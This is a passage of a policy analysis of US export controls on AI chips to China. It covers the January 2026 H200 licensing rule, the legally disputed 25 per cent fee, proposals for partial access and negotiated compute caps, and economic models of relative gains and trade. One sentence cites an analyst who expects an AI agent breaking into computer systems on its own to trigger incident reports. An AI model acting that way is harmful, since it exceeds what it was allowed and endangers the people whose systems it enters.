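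Finally, the buyers must be free to choose. In September 2025, soon after Washington reopened the H20 trade, Beijing banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF. President Trump approved the H200 in December, and four days later Sacks, citing news reports, said that "they're rejecting our chips". Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) records his view that China had worked out the American strategy. Nvidia later told investors that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales even where the United States had granted licences, Head Topics reports.

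ITIF takes Beijing's ban as proof that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. That may be right, but Beijing's ban also shows that lifting the American one would not open the market, because Beijing can protect Huawei by itself. ITIF proposes that Washington make access for American chips an aim of its trade talks. That would require Beijing to give up part of its long-standing drive for self-sufficiency.

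Chinese companies still want the chips, so Beijing may let some in without any trade deal. It would have most reason to allow imports when Huawei can't meet demand, and to block them again once Huawei can. Sales on those terms would add to China's compute when it is shortest of chips, while taking few customers from Huawei.

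## The cases for partial access and for negotiated limits

In 2026 the United States allowed China partial access to AI chips, a middle course between a ban and free trade. It blocked sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, licensed the H200 under conditions, and charged for that access. Supporters think the United States can keep some of the revenue and influence that come from selling while withholding most of the compute.

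People who favour negotiated limits reject the choice between selling and refusing for a different reason. They think an AI race endangers both countries whoever wins, so they want Washington and Beijing to accept restraints that bind both, such as caps on compute that each side could check.

### Ways to sell some chips but not all

A government that lets a rival buy chips can still restrict their quality, number, users, or price. The simplest approach is to sell only older chips. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Under this approach, China could buy better chips as American chips improved, even if it could make nothing comparable itself.

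John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would instead tie the limit to Chinese progress. In a July 2025 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he argued that officials should judge the H20 by how far it surpassed the chips China could make in quantity, rather than by how far it lagged behind American ones. He proposed a "floating technical benchmark" set slightly above what Chinese chipmakers could do at the time.

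Suppose the best American chip scores 800 on some measure of speed and the best Chinese one scores 100. Two years later the scores are 1,600 and 130. If China may buy chips up to half as fast as the American best, the limit rises from 400 to 800. If it may instead buy chips up to 10% faster than its own best, the limit rises only from 110 to 143.

Moolenaar gave the details in a second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) that August. Officials would reset the limit each year based on an intelligence assessment of Chinese chipmaking. They would also cap China's total compute, domestic and imported, at 10% of America's. He thinks that chips slightly better than Huawei's would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, and that the cap would stop them from using more chips to make up for weaker ones.

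The cap may be looser than it sounds. Moolenaar's letter puts Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 AI chips and American companies' purchases at about 14 million. If all these chips were equally powerful, a cap of 10% of the American figure would allow China 1.4 million chips, seven times what Huawei could make alone. China could import 1.2 million of them.

Under the cap, each extra Huawei chip would use up some of the import allowance, so Huawei's growth would not raise China's total until Huawei could fill the whole allowance by itself. After that, Beijing could ignore the cap.

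Moolenaar would let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same technical limit. A cloud company can log each job, turn away military users and block the training of a frontier model, none of which a chipmaker can do once its chip is in a Chinese data centre.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined several of these restrictions in its January 2026 rule. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has a processing performance of roughly 15,800, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Officials now judge each application on its merits, whereas they previously presumed denial. They still presume denial for chips shipped to China from a third country and for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

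The exporter has to meet five main conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Total exports of a model to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home since the model went on sale.
- The chips must not go to military users or to work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
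- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of remote users from China and certain other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are as powerful as the exporter says and no more.

The supply condition addresses the worry, also reported in CSIS's *Export Controls*, that Chinese orders take factory capacity from American ones. An exporter can show that it filled its American orders on time, but it is much harder to show what TSMC would have made with the same capacity if China had ordered nothing.

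The volume cap prevents Nvidia from designing another chip only for China, as it did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. But the cap applies to each model separately and sets no limit on China's total compute. If Washington later admitted Blackwell on the same terms, China could buy up to half as many chips of each model as American customers had bought.

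The bureau says it wants to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. That is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", and the bureau could still achieve it if China came close to parity.

The laboratory's tests of the chip cannot show how the buyer will use it, so the bureau relies heavily on information from the exporter and its Chinese customer, though it reserves the right to check. By May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of about 880,000 chips, including sales to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The rule excludes "military end users" as the export regulations define them, so a company can have such ties and still receive chips.

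Case-by-case review also leaves so much to the officials in charge that the same rule could produce many licences or almost none, depending on who applies it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. A bureau spokesperson defended the rule's security requirements as significant.

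### How the 25 per cent fee works

The licensing rule does not mention the fee that Trump announced in December 2025. He imposed it separately as an import duty in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*.

*The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (Fritz, 2026) explains how an import duty can work like a tax on exports, which the American Constitution forbids. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the licensing rule requires testing in the United States, so chips bound for China must enter the United States first and incur the 25 per cent duty. Importers can sometimes reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules that out. It also exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips going to China.

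The proclamation justifies the duty by citing America's dependence on foreign chipmaking. Fritz points out that no American factory makes the H200 or MI325X, so the duty has no domestic production of them to protect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the fee arrangement open to challenge on three grounds. The trade law behind it lets the president "adjust" imports, which may not include charging for exports. The export-control law prohibits fees in connection with licence applications. A court might also decide that the charge, though labelled an import charge, is an unconstitutional export tax. Lawfare argues that the fee breaks the export-control law. The chipmakers have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if they won.

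### A fee as a price on harm

When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, both expect to gain. If the sale also makes a strategic loss slightly more likely, other Americans bear most of that risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they usually recommend a tax equal to the harm. If one more chip raises the probability of a strategic loss by δ, and L is the size of that loss, the tax should be δ × L. Nvidia would then sell only when the price covered its own costs and the expected harm, so no sale would leave the United States worse off on average. Free trade and a ban are the extreme cases, with a tax of zero and a tax that no buyer would pay.

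A government that wants revenue would set the fee differently. Suppose Chinese companies would buy a million chips with no fee, and each $1,000 added to the fee reduces purchases by 50,000. A $10,000 fee would raise the most money, with China buying 500,000 chips and the Treasury collecting $5 billion. That fee depends only on demand, so it would be the same whether each chip did $100 of expected harm or $100,000.

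Neither the proclamation nor the licensing rule bases the 25 per cent rate on an estimate of harm. The rate is at least higher than the 15 per cent that Washington asked for on the weaker H20. But a percentage of the price is a poor guide to harm. If the price of a $30,000 chip fell to $20,000, the duty would fall from $7,500 to $5,000, although the chip would be just as powerful. The rate is also the same for an online shop as for a laboratory training a frontier model, and a chip made in the United States would not incur the duty.

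Even a well-chosen fee might not limit sales as intended, because Beijing could pay it on its companies' behalf. A volume cap is safer if the main danger is that China's total compute passes some critical level, since the cap directly limits how much is sold.

The revenue could also influence officials. When Washington took its 15 per cent share in 2025, Axios (2025) quoted a warning that the precedent "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses". This is hard to fix because the Constitution forbids export taxes, and a fee would look more like one the more openly the government presented it as the price of exporting to China. The courts allow charges for government services, but a fee that compensates for a security risk is not obviously such a charge, and a percentage of the chip's value looks even less like one.

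### Whether partial access combines the faults of both policies

Critics object that partial access gives China useful compute without creating lasting dependence, while American companies still lose sales of their best products. Moolenaar makes part of this argument in his August letter, where he says that chips even moderately better than those China can make would help Chinese AI developers compete with American ones. In his December letter on the H200, also from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he stressed total compute, as McGuire does.

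Events in 2026 gave the critics some support. Beijing let in only some of the H200s that Washington had approved, and hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Although the chips held there did no harm, they created no dependence.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule with a statement from Kessler, who defended it by saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News. In these remarks, neither man explained why a middle course should be better than both extremes.

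Partial access can be better than either a full ban or unrestricted sales if the benefits of selling come mostly from the first chips and the harm mostly from the last. A modest number of sales might be enough to keep many Chinese programmers using CUDA, while only a very large number would bring China near parity. The best policy would then be to sell until one more chip would do as much harm as good.

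But the first chips sold could also do much of the damage, because a weapons laboratory needs few of them. And Nvidia could keep Huawei from reaching the scale it needs only by taking most of its customers, so a small volume of sales would achieve little. Partial access therefore makes most sense to someone who fears China's total compute and values its dependence on American software, and much less to someone who mainly fears Chinese weapons programmes or mainly wants to hold Huawei back.

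### Why both countries might accept limits

Suppose the United States and China can each race or accept limits, with invented scores for each outcome. If both accept limits, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1, because they spend heavily and skimp on safety tests. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each scores 1 instead of 3.

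Inspection could change the result. Suppose a country caught cheating early enough scores only 1, because the other starts racing too. If the chance of being caught that early is d, cheating scores 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement when d is above one third. A deal can therefore work with imperfect inspection, as long as each side would catch the other often enough and soon enough.

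Compute is easier to inspect than most other inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. Denying China access could make inspection harder by pushing it towards Huawei chips, which American companies neither make nor track. But Beijing has already raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips, as Moolenaar notes, so it may not accept American tracking devices.

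Even with good inspection, the two countries would have to agree on the caps. Washington would want to preserve its advantage, perhaps at something like Moolenaar's ten-to-one ratio, and Beijing would have little reason to accept limits that kept it from catching up.

### Whether denial helps or hinders a deal

C, the cost of denial, should include the expected value lost if denial makes a valuable agreement less likely, and any increase in that likelihood should count as a benefit.

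Denying access could hinder an agreement by making the weaker side desperate enough to attempt the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. It could also damage trust. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) that Xi Jinping regularly complained about export controls in his talks with President Biden.

Chris McGuire says that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, denying China access might make Beijing readier to bargain by widening the American lead.

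But the same lead can make Washington less willing to accept limits. In the scoring example, suppose denial has put the United States so far ahead that a race would bring it 3.5 and China 0.5. China now has more to gain from mutual limits, but the United States prefers to race. Trump reasoned similarly after meeting Xi in September 2026. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Amodei would rather use the lead to improve safety, but that decision is the government's.

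Denial gives bargaining power only if Beijing wants the controls lifted and believes that Washington would lift them in exchange for a concession. China may care more about preventing new controls than about lifting existing ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" is very important for China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, is probably a "big red line".

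But American officials have not offered to trade the main controls. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September 2026 that export controls on national security grounds had been "off the table", The Korea Times reports. That position keeps the controls from being traded away for soybean sales, but it also rules out trading them for limits on AI.

The two countries did bargain over one set of controls in 2025. In September the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both then suspended their measures under a truce. The American measure had bargaining value, but Washington used it to get China to suspend controls that had followed that measure.

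The United States may also have given up some leverage for nothing. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that China has won an easing of the technology embargo while the United States has gained nothing strategically.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither government's account of the summit mentioned chip controls.

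The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems by itself. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

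None of these steps limits either country's compute. They suggest that some cooperation on AI is possible despite denial, since the main controls were in force throughout. But a warning channel is a weak test of this, because it requires very little of either side and helps both even if they keep racing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access took effect. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Trump had reportedly postponed still tougher chip limits before the trip, and told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and, as in its September account, did not mention chip controls.

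Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. She blamed the open split over chips in Trump's cabinet, which had left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

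## Whether a lead is worth paying for in itself

Two people can agree on every fact about the chip trade and still disagree about whether to sell, because they have different goals. If a sale is worth $10 billion to the United States and $20 billion to China, someone who wants Americans to be as well off as possible will approve it, because Americans gain $10 billion. Someone who wants the United States to stay as far ahead of China as it can will refuse, because China gains $10 billion more than the United States does.

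American law favours the second goal, at least for military power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 stresses the need to "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). Superiority is relative, so the United States can lose it even while its own forces improve. But according to the journal, the law and the reasoning behind it still centre on military technology, not on everything that makes a country powerful.

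### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists distinguish a state's absolute gains, meaning how much it gains, from its relative gains, meaning how much more or less it gains than another state. Joseph Grieco's much-cited *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argues that relative gains often decide whether states cooperate. No higher authority protects states, so each has to worry that a partner that gains more now will use that gain to acquire power over it later. Grieco argues that a state will therefore give up a large absolute gain if it expects its partner to gain even more.

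Grieco also put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992) sets out and criticises in *Neo-institutional realism*. In this formula, a deal is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight it gives to the gap between them. In the example above, the sale is worth 10 − 10k to the United States, so it should sell if k is below 1 and refuse if k is above 1.

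Lieshout points out that the formula is less strict than Grieco's verbal rule, under which a state refuses any deal that gives its partner more. Under the formula, a state with a k of 0.7 accepts a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, because 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state may accept an alliance that benefits its ally far more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. With chips, refusing a sale preserves the gap only if China can't get the same compute from Huawei or from a rented data centre.

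The same outcome can count as a gain or a loss depending on what it is compared with. In 1993 India and China reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed in 1962. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) treats this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted while China kept what it had. Compared with having no agreement at all, India may still have gained. Similarly, people who call a chip sale a loss for the United States sometimes compare it with a world in which China has no good chips, ignoring what China would have without the sale.

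Relative gains also matter less when a state has many others to compare itself with. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that they obstruct cooperation between two states but have much less effect in larger groups. If the chip example included eight other states, each as important as China, the sale would still put the United States $10 billion further behind China, but $10 billion further ahead of each of the eight. On average, the United States would gain about $7.8 billion relative to the other nine.

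Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). The dispute matters less for frontier AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else that the two-state case fits better. An ally such as the Netherlands, which isn't competing for first place, may have less reason to care about the gap.

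Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states worry about a rival gaining more than they do because of the constraints they face rather than their preferences. A state that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a rival's gains if the rival can use them to take something from it by force.

If China could use its extra $10 billion to take $15 billion from the United States, an attack that cost China $5 billion would be worth making, and the United States would end up $5 billion worse off for having sold the chips. An attack that cost China $20 billion would not be worth making, so the United States would keep its $10 billion and the gap would do no harm. Relative gains therefore matter most when using force costs little. Grieco thought this approach constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to care about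 relative gains.

Powell's argument implies that a lead is worth only what it prevents, which depends on what China could do with more compute and what it would lose by doing so. The lead would be worth more if AI made cyberattacks cheap, but it is worth less because nuclear weapons make a full-scale war ruinous for both sides. Someone who wants America to be first for its own sake would pay for the lead even if it prevented nothing.

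### How the shape of the harm decides the policy

A very small model can show how the value of the lead affects the number of chips to sell. Let x be the number of chips sold to China, π (the Greek letter pi) the profit on each chip, h(x) the amount of lead lost, and λ (lambda) the weight that the government puts on its lead. The government chooses x to make this as large as possible:

πx − λh(x)

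If the lead matters only because it lowers the chance of a strategic loss, λh(x) is the same quantity as Δp × L. If the government also values being first in itself, λ is larger.

The best policy depends on how h grows. In a made-up example, each chip earns $20,000, so a million chips earn $20 billion. One official, the dove, would pay $10 billion for a month of lead, while another, the hawk, would pay $40 billion.

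Suppose first that harm accelerates, so that h = x²/2 with x in millions of chips. The first million chips shorten the lead by half a month, and the second million by another month and a half. At volume x, selling slightly more shortens the lead at a rate of x months per million chips. The government should therefore sell until π = λx, so the best volume is π/λ. The dove would sell two million chips, earning $40 billion and losing two months worth $20 billion. The hawk would sell half a million. However large λ becomes, the best volume never falls to zero, because the first few chips do almost no harm.

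But it's possible to sell too many. At twice the best volume, the profit only just covers the harm, and selling more than that is worse than a ban. If the hawk is right about the value of the lead, that threshold is a million chips.

If every chip does the same harm, so that h = ax, the government gains π − λa on each chip it lets through. It should let through as many as China will buy if π exceeds λa, and none if λa exceeds π. No volume in between is better than both. With a equal to one month per million chips, the dove would allow all sales and the hawk would ban them, and the switch comes at λ = $20 billion a month.

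An official who values a month of lead at $19 billion would want free trade, while one who values it at $21 billion would want a ban. Quah (2025) gets a similar jump in a model of national security policy, in which security concerns have little effect until they pass a threshold and then have a disproportionate one. Small changes of view in Washington could therefore produce swings as large as those in American chip policy since 2025, though trade bargaining can also explain those swings.

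Extra chips may also matter little until China has enough to train a frontier model or come close to parity. The government should then sell at least up to that threshold, since those sales earn money without doing harm. The amount it can safely sell is less than the threshold, because imported chips add to those that China makes, rents or smuggles. If those sources already put China at the threshold, no further sales are harmless. The threshold may also rise over time, since leading training runs keep using more compute.

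Most of the harm can instead come from the first chips sold. That is the worry about weapons laboratories, and the same is true if the lead is measured as a ratio. Say America has 100 units of compute and China has five, a lead of 20 to 1. Selling China five units cuts the lead to 10 to 1. Selling it another five cuts the lead only to about 6.7 to 1.

A cautious government that sells only a few chips can then do worse than one that bans sales or one that sells freely. Suppose the first million chips shorten the lead by two months, each further million shortens it by half a month, and each month of lead is worth $15 billion. Selling one million chips earns $20 billion and does $30 billion of harm, a net loss of $10 billion. Selling three million earns $60 billion and does $45 billion of harm, a net gain of $15 billion.

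These shapes correspond to positions in the chip debate. Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is close to the constant-harm case and tends to support a ban. The older "sliding scale" approach resembles the threshold case. The January 2026 rule on the H200 makes most sense if harm accelerates.

Nobody has measured how China's chance of reaching parity changes as it gets more chips. The chance could rise slowly while China is far behind, quickly as it gets close, and hardly at all once it has caught up. In that case, the same number of chips could be harmless in one year and decisive in another.

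Many supporters of sales would accept a high λ but dispute h. Jensen Huang argues that selling chips protects the lead by weakening Huawei. If he is right, h is negative for at least some volumes, and the United States should sell those chips even at no profit. Marco Macchiavelli and his critics at CSIS disagree over lost profits and competitive position, which is closer to a dispute about the goal itself.

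### What changes when income is not the only goal

Economists have recently built much larger models of the same choice. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (Lam and Santacreu, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, studies companies that license their technology abroad for royalties. When two countries grow apart politically, the foreign licensee becomes more likely to break the contract. The technology's owner charges higher royalties to cover part of this risk, but less technology crosses the border.

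In the October 2025 version of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a lasting rise in political distance between the United States and China brings the United States a modest net gain, and a government that cares only about consumption has no reason to add export controls. If the government also cares about its relative technological leadership, controls can be worth their cost. If tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy lies between free trade and a full ban.

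Lam and Santacreu have since rewritten the abstract twice, and the claims about export controls have gradually disappeared from it.

| Claim in the abstract | 22 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case for controls if only consumption counts | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| A case for controls can arise once leadership counts | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Best policy stops short of a ban when tightness raises the risk of retaliation | Yes | Absent | Absent |
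| Royalties respond to political distance differently from goods trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In their February 2026 abstract, Lam and Santacreu kept the contrast between consumption and leadership but no longer mentioned retaliation. In July they described the paper as being about licensing, innovation and unequal effects on welfare, and did not mention export controls. Leaving the retaliation result out of the abstract doesn't retract it, but it would be wrong to cite it as the paper's current main finding.

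The contrast between consumption and leadership doesn't follow automatically from the fact that controls cost money. A country that dominates a market can sometimes raise its income by selling less at a higher price, so controls could have been worthwhile in a model even when only consumption counts.

The result about retaliation is more fragile, as the small model shows. Suppose a full ban is worth $10 billion before retaliation, half a ban is worth $5 billion, and retaliation costs $10 billion. If retaliation is certain after a full ban but only 25% likely after half a ban, the half ban is worth $2.5 billion and the full ban nothing. If retaliation is 50% likely after half a ban, the half ban is worth nothing either. In this simple case, a partial ban is better than both a full ban and no ban only if the risk of retaliation rises faster and faster as controls tighten.

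In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025), trade encourages companies to do more research by giving them a larger market, and it spreads knowledge along with the goods. Export controls therefore deprive China of American knowledge, but they also weaken American companies' incentive to do research by shrinking their market.

Ma and colleagues used patent citations from 1996 to 2019 to measure how much trade spreads knowledge between countries. Countries that trade a lot may share knowledge for other reasons, so they studied changes in trade that had outside causes, such as better aircraft that cut the cost of shipping light, valuable goods over long distances. They found that 10% more trade brings roughly 3 to 5% more knowledge sharing.

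They then simulated American controls on dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Chinese companies in those industries did more research of their own, but not enough to replace the knowledge they lost. American companies did less research. Technology declined in both countries, and real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In a 2026 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues still find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

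Someone who cares only about American income would reject a policy with that result, but someone who cares about the gap between the two countries might welcome it, since the share of income China loses is more than six times as large. Ma and colleagues work out the best American tariffs on trade with China for each goal. If the United States wants only to raise its own income, it should subsidise exports to China in industries such as computing and machinery, because the larger market would stimulate American research. American income would rise by 3.95% and Chinese income by 6.49%. If it also wants to lower Chinese income, it should put prohibitive taxes on exports to China. American income would then rise by only 1.43%, and Chinese income would fall by 1.05%.

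Grieco's formula gives a rough idea of how much the United States would have to care about the gap with China to prefer the restrictive policy. If k is the weight it puts on that gap, the open policy is worth 3.95 − 2.54k and the restrictive policy is worth 1.43 + 2.48k. The two are equal when k is about 0.5, so the restrictive policy is better for anyone who would give up more than half a percentage point of American income to narrow China's advantage by one point.

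That figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI chips, because the model covers whole industries and patent citations may be a poor measure of what a Chinese laboratory gains from a chip it runs but can't copy. Lowering China's income is also a crude goal for a government that mainly fears Chinese AI. A policy could slow China's AI a great deal while barely affecting its income, or do the reverse.

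### How much of the harm is military

A government that follows Powell will want to know how much of what it sells strengthens the rival's forces. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) adds a military to a standard model of trade. In each country, households and the military both buy goods, and the government cares about what households consume and how its military compares with the other side's.

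The best tax on an export depends on what share of its sales ends up with the foreign military, directly or through other products, and what share comes back as imports, since taxing those sales raises prices at home. Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chip exports to China. Roughly 20 cents of every dollar's worth reaches the Chinese military, and 10 cents returns to American buyers inside electronics. The military share matters more when the government puts more weight on winning a conflict.

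The best tax is also lower if Chinese buyers can easily switch to domestic chips, because the tax then does little to hinder the Chinese military. China's shortage of good domestic chips therefore strengthens the case for restricting American ones, and that case will weaken if Huawei catches up.

Alekseev and Lin would normally prefer a tax to a ban. But if the government can only choose between banning a good and trading it freely, a ban is the better choice once the ideal tax is high enough. The legality of America's 25 per cent fee is in doubt. If a court struck it down, a ban could become the second-best policy, even for someone who would rather have kept the tax.

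Alekseev and Lin use military budgets to estimate how much weight a government puts on winning. They assume that it spends on its forces until the last tax dollar does as much good there as it would if households kept it. From this they infer that the United States values winning a conflict with China at about 2.5 times its annual GDP. The estimate is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stocks, and allowing wages and other input prices to adjust changes it by 0.7 to 0.9 times GDP.

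This estimates what the government appears to believe, so it isn't evidence that the government is right. If Washington spends too much on defence, the method overstates the value of winning. The figure also doesn't measure the harm from parity in AI, since China could draw level without any war.

In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) ask when a technological leader should share what it knows with a weaker country. In their model, each country divides its resources between weapons ("guns") and goods to consume ("butter"). If peace holds, each consumes its own butter. If conflict breaks out, they fight over both countries' butter, and each gets a share equal to its share of the guns.

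Better technology makes the weaker country richer, which leaves more for both countries to divide. But it also leads both to arm more. The leader loses overall if the weaker country puts most of its new resources into weapons, which it does when it is very poor and conflict is likely.

The equations can be solved for the extreme case in which conflict is certain. A leader with 100 units of resources, facing a rival with 10, ends up with about 54 units of butter. If new technology raises the rival to 30, the rival still puts everything into guns and the leader's butter drops to about 35 units. If the technology raises the rival to 100, each country puts half its resources into guns and ends up with 50 units of butter. So the leader loses far more from a partial catch-up than from a complete one. This fits two of the paper's main results, that leaders are more likely to block a transfer when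 the gap is large and when the weaker country can absorb only part of the technology. Blocking a transfer can create a "low-technology trap", in which a poor country stays poor because a richer one fears it.

In an earlier version, Camacho and colleagues' central finding is that technology is less likely to flow from leaders to weaker countries when the gap is wide, security is low and the ability to absorb technology is limited. They also tested the theory against cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as the sign of conflict, and found that technology did flow less often under those conditions. This suggests that governments or companies behave roughly as the model predicts, but not that they are wise to do so.

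In the model, a leader can lose from sharing only if the other country starts with less than a third of the leader's resources. China's economy is well over half the size of America's, so by that measure the United States would gain by sharing. If chip production is the relevant measure, China is far below a third, and the case for blocking is much stronger.

The advice also depends on treating conflict as a division of goods in which even the loser keeps a share. In the model, the chance of conflict is the same whatever the two countries do. Dario Amodei fears a conflict that one side wins outright, or one caused by parity. The model rules out both, so anyone with the same fears has reason to put less trust in its case for sharing.

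### Whether dependence is worth more than distance

A government can care a great deal about security and still want to sell to a rival. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) starts from the idea that countries usually bargain to avoid fighting. A country that would suffer less from a conflict can demand more, because it has less need to keep the peace. Kooi calls this ability to withstand conflict "resilience".

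Private companies affect the resilience of both countries but have no reason to take that effect into account. When Nvidia sells a chip to China, the sale may change how much Beijing would lose in a conflict, and so how much Washington could get from Beijing in a negotiation. Nvidia neither pays for that effect nor profits from it. Kooi describes this as a missing market for bargaining power. Economists would call it an externality, like the strategic risk that a well-designed export fee would charge for.

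In Kooi's model, a country can weaken an adversary's position by trading freely in peacetime and threatening heavy trade taxes in a conflict. If, without American chips, China would have an income of 100 in peace and 90 in a conflict, it would give up as much as 10 to avoid the conflict. If cheap American chips raise its peacetime income to 104, and America would cut them off in a conflict, China would give up as much as 14, so the United States gains bargaining power by making China better off in peacetime.

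Kooi gives Russian gas as an example of a related strategy. By selling gas cheaply, Russia could encourage Germany to invest in factories that would lose much of their value if the gas stopped. Chips are less suited to this strategy, because a chip that China has already bought keeps working after sales stop. Rented compute is closer to gas, since an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once. So a government that wants a rival to depend on it should prefer renting out chips to selling them. John Moolenaar also recommends this, for different reasons.

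Dependence could also make war less likely by giving both countries more to lose. The models of Alekseev and Lin and of Camacho and colleagues leave this effect out because they fix the chance of conflict in advance. If chip sales reduced that chance, these models would overstate the value of denial.

Kooi's framework is less favourable to selling chips to China as a way to pay for American research. He argues that a government should target its goal as directly as possible. If it wants more domestic production capacity, it should subsidise investment in that capacity and not intervene in trade. By the same reasoning, a government that wants more research should subsidise research directly. Ma and colleagues find that the case for subsidising exports to China is much weaker when the United States can subsidise its own industries instead. Alekseev and Lin find industrial policy five times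 as effective as trade policy at improving America's military position.

A research subsidy could therefore pay for the next American chip without adding to China's compute. But taxpayers would have to fund it, and as Kooi acknowledges, his principle applies only when the government has enough other tools. If Congress refused to pay, selling chips to China could still be the best practical way to support American research.

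## How much the seller loses

C, the cost in the inequality, is what the whole country loses, including from any retaliation by China. The part that outsiders can best measure starts with the sales that American companies would otherwise have made. People often use this lost revenue to measure the cost of denial because companies publish their revenue. But only some of that money would have become American profit, and companies recover some of the profit when other customers buy the chips.

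### From a refused order to a national loss

Suppose the United States stops Nvidia from filling $10 billion of Chinese orders. Nvidia loses that revenue but saves the cost of making the chips, which was 25% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). At that rate, it saves $2.5 billion and loses $7.5 billion of gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods). Much of the $2.5 billion would have been income for TSMC in Taiwan and Korean memory makers rather than for Americans.

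Nvidia can also offer the freed factory capacity to someone else. If other customers buy 80% of the chips at the same price, its loss falls to $1.5 billion. As a formula, the loss is:

R × m × (1 − f)

R is the value of the refused orders, m is the share of the price left after direct costs, and f is the share of the freed chips that other customers buy at the same price. If f is 1, Nvidia loses nothing.

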